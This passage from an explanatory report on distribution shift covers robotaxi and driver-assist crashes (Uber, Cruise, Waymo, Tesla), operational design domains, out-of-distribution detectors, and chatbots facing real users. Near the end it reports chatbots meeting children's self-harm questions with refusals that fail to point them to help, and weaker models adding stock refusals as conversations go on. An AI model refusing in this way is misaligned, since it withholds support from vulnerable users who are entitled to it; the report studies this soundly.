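| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that each time the software changed the woman's classification, it stopped using her earlier positions and predicted her path from the type of object alone. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design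 did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and it did nothing for the first second of that time. Uber had added this pause so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

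The repeated reclassification used up time in which the car could have stopped. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still about 48 metres away.

Two simulations support this account, though both come from companies with an interest in the result. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it. The newer software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking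 more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and people cross roads away from crosswalks in every city. The scene differed from development conditions only because the designers had left it out, and they could easily have foreseen it. The logs do not show why the classification kept changing. Investigators would have to examine the training data to find out whether it included too few people pushing bicycles.

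The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the software, as the probable cause. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. This division seems fair because Uber knew that its unfinished system would make mistakes and relied on one person to catch them.

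### What a Cruise car did after a collision

By 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October one of them hit a woman and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's, with a Nissan approaching her. The robotaxi's software was tracking both and predicted paths that would lead them to collide, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph. From then on the software tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and braking then would have avoided hitting her. The software sent the braking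 command half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

The car's software misclassified its collision with the woman as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, which is often sensible. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the situation, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because the software treated a wheel slipping against her body as a fault in the car's motion. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

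Before the first impact, the car recognised a pedestrian but mishandled the danger she was in. The dragging was a different kind of failure. The software did not recognise that a person was under the car, so it chose a manoeuvre meant for another situation. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, which suggests the system worked as designed in a situation the design did not cover.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much the car could have foreseen. Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stuck in traffic a few feet away was enough warning. Exponent's report partly supports Koopman, since one contributing factor it lists is the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane. Exponent also accepts that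 an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact without checking.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gave a rate of one every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in injury.

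Investigators can use a car's records only if they know what to ask for. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise later acknowledged that it had not.

### A towed pickup, chains and gates

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move.

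This is the clearest case of a new scene. A vehicle normally moves in the direction it faces or follows the vehicle towing it, and this pickup did neither. The second collision also shows how errors spread through a fleet, because the two Waymo cars ran the same software and the second was likely to repeat the first one's error. Waymo updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024. Articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle, were already a known difficulty in the industry. Cruise had recalled its software in 2023 because it could mispredict them, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.

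In Waymo's next case, its cars hit much more ordinary objects (chains, gates and similar barriers) at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, again without injuring anyone. NHTSA had identified seven of these collisions by May 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the objects.

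If the sensors barely register a thin chain, the car has a perception problem, but if the software detects a gate and treats it as passable, the car is responding wrongly to a scene it recognised. Waymo does not distinguish between the two in its report, and it entered "not reported" for the cause. Gates are familiar to drivers, and Waymo had identified these collisions as an area for improvement before NHTSA began to investigate. The collisions are best seen as part of the long tail, since gates and chains come in many designs.

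### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on past the flashing lights. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

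By this account, a software change made a familiar scene dangerous. The cars had encountered stopped school buses before, and the feature for making way caused this trouble only when combined with the new predictions. Because the change was in the software rather than in road conditions, this is not distribution shift in the strict sense. But the consequence is similar, since test results and safe miles from the earlier software no longer described the cars on the road.

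Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations linked to the fault but had not hit anyone. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

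Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply, citing 19 incidents that the district had documented. Waymo declined the district's request. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 incidents by late January and that violations continued after the recall. The NTSB then opened its own investigation.

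One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these facts as preliminary. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

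The software had stopped for the bus, but its confidence was apparently too low for it to stay stopped without confirmation. The human check, which Waymo had added for safety, then led the car to drive on when it should have waited. Fixing the August fault would not have prevented this. A remote worker's mistake is not distribution shift either, although a system that needs help with a common scene leaves people to handle some of the difficulty.

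In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

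NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. Even if most came after the fix, the fix may have reduced their rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since is much longer. For example, 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the following year would mean that the monthly rate had fallen by nearly 80%. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem. They could come from the original fault, remote workers' mistakes or something else, and NHTSA has not yet determined which.

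### A power cut across San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and in some cases to ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

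Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute from automated cars, or 40 in all. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes, even though no single request is harder than before.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars handled the dark signals without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, some because of ordinary congestion. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In a separate filing, San Francisco cited three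 events in which automated cars directly affected the fire department's response.

The cars recognised dark traffic signals and mostly handled them well, but they met them far more often than before. This is covariate shift, because a dark signal still called for the same response. A test that presented dark junctions one at a time would probably have given good results, because the weak point was the group of remote workers that all the cars shared. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and Waymo's remedies are consistent with that view. The company now gets an automatic alert when requests for remote help surge, and it can mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

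### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Despite these cases, overall crash figures are very good. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in the five areas where it has driven most. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

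Waymo produced these figures itself, using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA for its own cars and police records for human drivers. It adjusted the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusted for those that human drivers never report. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, also by Waymo's researchers, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Quartz (2026) notes that the research includes work with the insurer Swiss Re, but also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's role gives outsiders a reason to repeat the analysis, and they can do so because the company identifies the crash reports it used. But small biases in the method can't explain differences this large, at least on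 the kinds of road where the cars drive.

Automated cars can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in rare scenes, partly because the rate counts only crashes. It does not include cases where a car blocks a fire engine or illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so the 12 school-bus citations did not affect it.

Even failures that cause injuries may barely change the average crash rate if the scene is rare enough. Cruise's estimate implies that the fault in its cars would cause between 0.01 and 0.1 collisions with a risk of serious injury per million miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A company could leave a fault like Cruise's unfixed and still have a much better record than human drivers if its cars did well everywhere else.

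The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that if the school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before then did not predict how the new version would behave. Waymo's recall report supports the premise that the failures were new. Koopman's argument does not undermine the crash comparison as a record of the past, and the crash rate has stayed low through many updates.

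Comparing automated cars with human drivers on a particular task requires separate counts for that task. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed school-bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo maintained that its cars did better than humans. Both claims are uncertain because the counts depend on how violations are observed. Most reports came from Austin, where the buses carry cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses. Koopman also reports that only 2% of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. A fault in shared software can recur in any car in the fleet until the company corrects it, but a successful correction removes the fault from every car at once.

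## Limits on where an automated car may drive, and how well they hold

An automated car's test results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, so a company can reduce distribution shift by restricting where and when the car drives. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. An ODD keeps deployment within the conditions that development covered, whereas most remedies for shift try to make the development data resemble deployment conditions.

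### From a written domain to a safe stop

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. J3016 divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human driver as long as it stays within its ODD. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a human could.

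A company first has to describe the conditions in which its car may drive. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives developers a common vocabulary in three parts. Scenery covers road types, junctions and temporary features such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather and light. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own movement, including its speed. A simple ODD might limit the car to divided highways without roadworks, in daylight and no more than light rain, at up to 65 mph.

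The company then tests the car in some combinations of conditions within those limits and assumes that the car will handle the rest. It can't test them all. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as no, light or moderate rain, make 59,049 combinations.

At Level 2, J3016 requires the driver to notice when the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. From Level 3 upwards, the car must detect this itself. A Level 3 car can then signal a human to take over, but a Level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

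A car may need time to reach a safe place to stop. Suppose heavy rain begins just after a car passes a freeway exit at 65 mph, and the next exit is two miles ahead. Even if the car detects the rain at once, it will spend almost two minutes outside its ODD, and stopping in a live lane could be more dangerous than driving on. Developers therefore need the car to drive tolerably well for a while in conditions that the ODD excludes.

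### Two deaths on roads with crossing traffic

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla using it near Williston, Florida, drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck that was turning left across the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot's steering feature for limited-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and no truck can turn across the road. The highway at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the driver could still use Autopilot there.

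In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. It added that the car's design let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

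The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to check that the carmakers had done so. NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, partly because the emergency braking systems of the time were not meant to handle crossing traffic.

On 1 March 2019, a very similar crash killed a Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida. He turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before his car, traveling at 69 mph, hit a truck crossing the road. The car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight of those seconds. This time the contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Tesla's failure to limit where the system worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits.

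Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use it. J3016 partly supports this view, since it makes the driver responsible for deciding when to switch on a Level 2 system. But the standard defines an ODD for such systems too, and Tesla had described one in its manual. A car with satellite positioning and a map can usually detect whether it is on a freeway or a road with junctions. General Motors already sold a system, Super Cruise, that worked only on highways the company had mapped. So the NTSB seems right that Tesla could have enforced its limit.

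In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, while disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis. It added alerts and extra checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from limited-access highways, but it did not block the feature there. NHTSA opened a review of that remedy four months later. (A driver who takes a system onto roads it was not built for is also an example of scope creep.)

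### A car that slowed for a flood

Waymo controls where its cars go, so no passenger can take one outside its operational design domain. The company can still set the limits in the wrong place, or the car can respond badly when it reaches one. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. Waymo describes the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles.

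In this case the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but Waymo does not explain why the software responded the same way to water that might be impassable. More training images of floods might not have helped, because the car had already recognised the water.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a faster road was likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

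The interim remedy does not require the car to judge water depth from a distance. But a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a weather forecast would not predict it. A cautious rule also closes many usable roads. If a storm warning takes 50 roads out of service for six hours, and two of them flood for an hour each, Waymo loses 298 hours of usable road to avoid two hours of flooded road. A taxi company may accept that, since its cars can often take another route, but it loses more usable road with each condition it adds to the list.

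### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had already driven on California freeways for years. The company later restricted or stopped freeway driving several times because its cars kept entering lanes closed for construction.

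| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo then suspends freeway driving |
| 12 June | Waymo files its first freeway recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
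| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway driving elsewhere too |
| 19 November | Waymo files its second freeway recall |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives at least two causes for the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger in one of those cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where lanes were merging.

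A failure to recognise a closure may result from too few similar closures in the development data, but Waymo has not published the data that would show this. Prioritising the wrong hazard is a planning error, which could happen even if the software identified every cone. The June update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

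The later incidents show that these measures were not enough. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether incidents per mile fell.

It is also unclear how soon the cars failed again after the November update. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that three cars did so on 9 November. If there were two incidents, the second came three days after the update. If there was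 only one and it happened on 5 November, it came before the update and isn't evidence of whether the update worked. Two incidents seem more likely, because Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, also says that the three cars in the recall report entered the closure after the update.

A different kind of failure occurred on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them, when a Waymo car tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

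### The regulator's case and Waymo's

The California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier corrective measures. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction on freeway driving covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Before lifting it, the DMV wants Waymo to show that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

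Waymo replied that the construction-zone episodes on Route 101 were "largely isolated incidents" and had caused no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car and still runs its service on ordinary streets.

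The second freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo described this recall and another filed the same day as standard steps in refining its technology. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that Waymo fixed this fault before filing.

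The lack of collisions is only somewhat reassuring. If the 24 reported incidents were independent trials, zero collisions would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 12% per incident. But 15 of them happened on just three days, so they were not independent. Several cars with the same software probably met the same closure and made the same mistake, which means the 24 incidents provide less evidence than 24 independent trials would. The clustering also makes "isolated" a poor description. The DMV's case is stronger, since the problem came back after a recall meant to fix it.

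A ban on all freeways also keeps cars out of open lanes, but it is easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes alone. Waymo could obey the narrower ban only if its cars or staff knew which lanes were closed, and the cars had failed to recognize closures. Staff can put planned closures on the map in advance, as Waymo tried to do after April, but road crews may start late or move the cones. Whether a road is a freeway is much easier to establish, so a regulator can enforce a freeway ban without relying on the cars' ability to recognize closed lanes.

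### Differences that no category names

An ODD uses everyday terms such as "rain", "night" and "freeway", but a model may depend on other features of the images. Two freeways can fit the same description while one has worn lane markings, tall concrete barriers or an unusual pattern of cones, and the model may fail on only one of them. Similarly, nobody could have predicted from the names of the Toronto hospitals' blood tests which change would harm the model.

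Developers can make the categories finer, for example by adding "freeway with a lane closed by cones", but this multiplies the combinations to test. It also helps only once somebody has noticed that the difference matters, which often happens only after a failure. Few engineers would have thought to list a police car deliberately holding back traffic, although this is a normal event on American freeways.

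Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the region a model has learned, which can leave out rare traffic signs. The learned region also has gaps. If developers choose the settings with the best overall score, the model may never learn a particular sign, even one that appears in plenty of training images. A car can therefore be well within its ODD and still meet conditions its model can't handle.

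### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector compares what the car senses with the development data, so it can respond to differences that nobody listed in advance. If the input looks too unfamiliar, the car can slow down, request help from a remote worker or begin a safe stop.

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. A sign classifier gives each type of sign a probability, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest one is below a threshold. This method can miss unfamiliar objects, because models are often very confident about things that were not in their training data. Even so, it did best overall in a comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, though no method was best on every dataset and model.

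Another approach measures distance from the familiar data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. If μ is the average list for familiar images and Σ is a table of how the numbers vary together, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose two of the numbers are the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5. If the road is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the sky is 1.5 below, as at floodlit roadworks at night, the distance is 6.7. The detector would raise an alarm because this combination is rare, even though each number is ordinary by itself.

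A third method trains a network called an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct familiar images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error triggers the alarm.

Out-of-distribution detectors do worst on inputs that look familiar but mean something different. For example, an open lane and a closed one may differ only by a row of cones, which occupies a small part of the image. Hodge and colleagues call detecting such inputs as reliably as more obvious ones an open challenge. Detectors can also miss errors the model makes within the range of its training data, because the images involved may closely resemble those it was trained on.

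General detectors also flag differences that do not matter. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a general detector would probably flag the change. An ideal detector would ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, but building one requires knowing what is relevant.

A detector of unfamiliar scenes that checks once a second and is wrong 1% of the time will raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the car meets an unfamiliar scene once every 100 hours and the detector catches 95% of them, there will be about 3,800 false alarms for each correct one. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but at 65 mph the car travels 29 metres during each second of waiting. False alarms also tend to come in runs, because successive images are so alike, so some will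 still meet this requirement.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs probably would not have prevented most of Waymo's failures. In the flood, the software had already detected the water. When cars in the Bay Area gave other hazards priority over the cones, they had already recognized the cones. A detector would most likely have helped at the Phoenix closures, where the cars missed the signs altogether, but ordinary closure signs might not have looked unfamiliar enough to trigger an alarm.

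Published tests give little evidence of how much safer a detector of unfamiliar data makes a car. According to Hodge and colleagues, most research measures how unfamiliar data affects a single component, without tracing how the error changes what the vehicle does. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers choose, and very few papers report how long a detector takes to run. Some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe", although a car can handle many new scenes well and fail in a familiar one.

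## Chatbots with real users and in long conversations

A taxi company can keep its cars off freeways, but people can type anything into a general-purpose chatbot, at any length and in any state of mind. Developers train the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot on so much text, including slang, misspellings and expressions of grief, that few messages are unlike anything in the development data. The shift is mainly between the messages that developers use to test the model and the ones that people send it, which differ in form and in how often each kind appears.

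A test prompt is often a single message, written by an expert, that contains everything needed to answer it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that most evaluation takes this form, although records of real chats show that people often leave out details. Real users may also be upset, and some continue a conversation for a very long time.

For a chatbot, the input x is the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, so a wrong statement in the second reply becomes part of the input for the third. P_dep(x) therefore depends partly on how the chatbot behaves, whereas an X-ray doesn't depend on what a model concluded about the previous patient. The right answers can also differ between exams and real use. When a user's message is incomplete, the best reply is often a question, but an exam made up of complete questions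 gives no credit for asking one.

### A trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence on real users comes from a randomised trial in Britain, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 adults acted out medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

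When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

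In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The first loss fits the definition of distribution shift, because the models had done well on complete descriptions and were now receiving incomplete ones. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in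 a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second loss is mostly a problem of poor interface rather than distribution shift, because the right condition was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions, and their shorter lists were also less likely to include a correct condition. A chatbot that presented its advice more clearly might avoid much of this loss even if it received the same messages.

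The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. The participants were not ill and worked from a doctor's description of the symptoms. This probably made the task easier than describing their own, but they also had less reason to be careful. In the Kenyan study, clinicians wrote the notes that the model read, which avoids much of the first loss.

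### Why simulated patients did not predict this

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second LLM to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios, running ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the rates for human participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

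The simulation could not show which scenarios would cause trouble, as it could have if it had been too optimistic by a constant amount. If human scores rose in step with simulated ones, the regression slope between them would be 1. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. For choosing an action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. With only ten scenarios per model, these figures are imprecise, but they are far from 1. Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how users would do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%.

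Other studies suggest why simulated users do so well. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people searching for information, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. A classifier could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.88. Instructing the simulator to be terse or showing it real examples barely changed this, and only altering the simulating model closed the gap. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users also made fewer grammatical errors and gave chatbots much more positive feedback. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of realism, while humans scored 92.7.

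In medicine, simulated users are probably a second source of shift, because the LLM playing the patient has medical knowledge. It is likely to mention the symptoms that matter and to recognise the right diagnosis when the chatbot suggests it. Most participants in the trial could do neither reliably.

### When the user is a child

Children use the same chatbots as adults, and a chatbot often has no way to tell them apart. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to physical health, and gave them to 13 models in three ways. The first version gave no sign of the user's age. The second added a clue, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing. In the third, the question had no clue, but the developer's instructions stated the age. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to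 5 on how suitable it was for a child.

With no clue, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. A clue raised scores by 0.89 points on average. Stating the age raised them by 1.67, bringing every model above 3.8 and the best to 4.98. When there was no clue, the most common fault in the replies was a poor match to a child's level of understanding (88.0%), followed by too little protective guidance (79.6%). On questions about self-harm, 83.8% of replies declined to answer but did not adequately direct the child to help.

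Many of the low-scoring replies might have been fine for an adult, so this is concept shift. The input leaves out the user's age, just as the records in the COVID-19 mortality example left out vaccination. The models did much better when they had the age, so they evidently could produce suitable answers. A reliable way to establish who is asking might therefore help more than further training on children's questions.

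Arif and colleagues also had an LLM play a child who asked five questions in a row. The stronger models' scores held steady, but several weaker models scored lower with each reply, and the largest average drop was 0.959 points. Stating the child's age raised scores but did not slow the decline. The later replies were worse mainly because they contained more stock refusals and less emotional support, not more harmful material. This part of the evidence is weaker because human reviewers rated only 70% of a sample of the simulated questions as clearly childlike, and nobody calibrated the AI judge's scores against experts' scores.

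### Instructions that arrive in pieces

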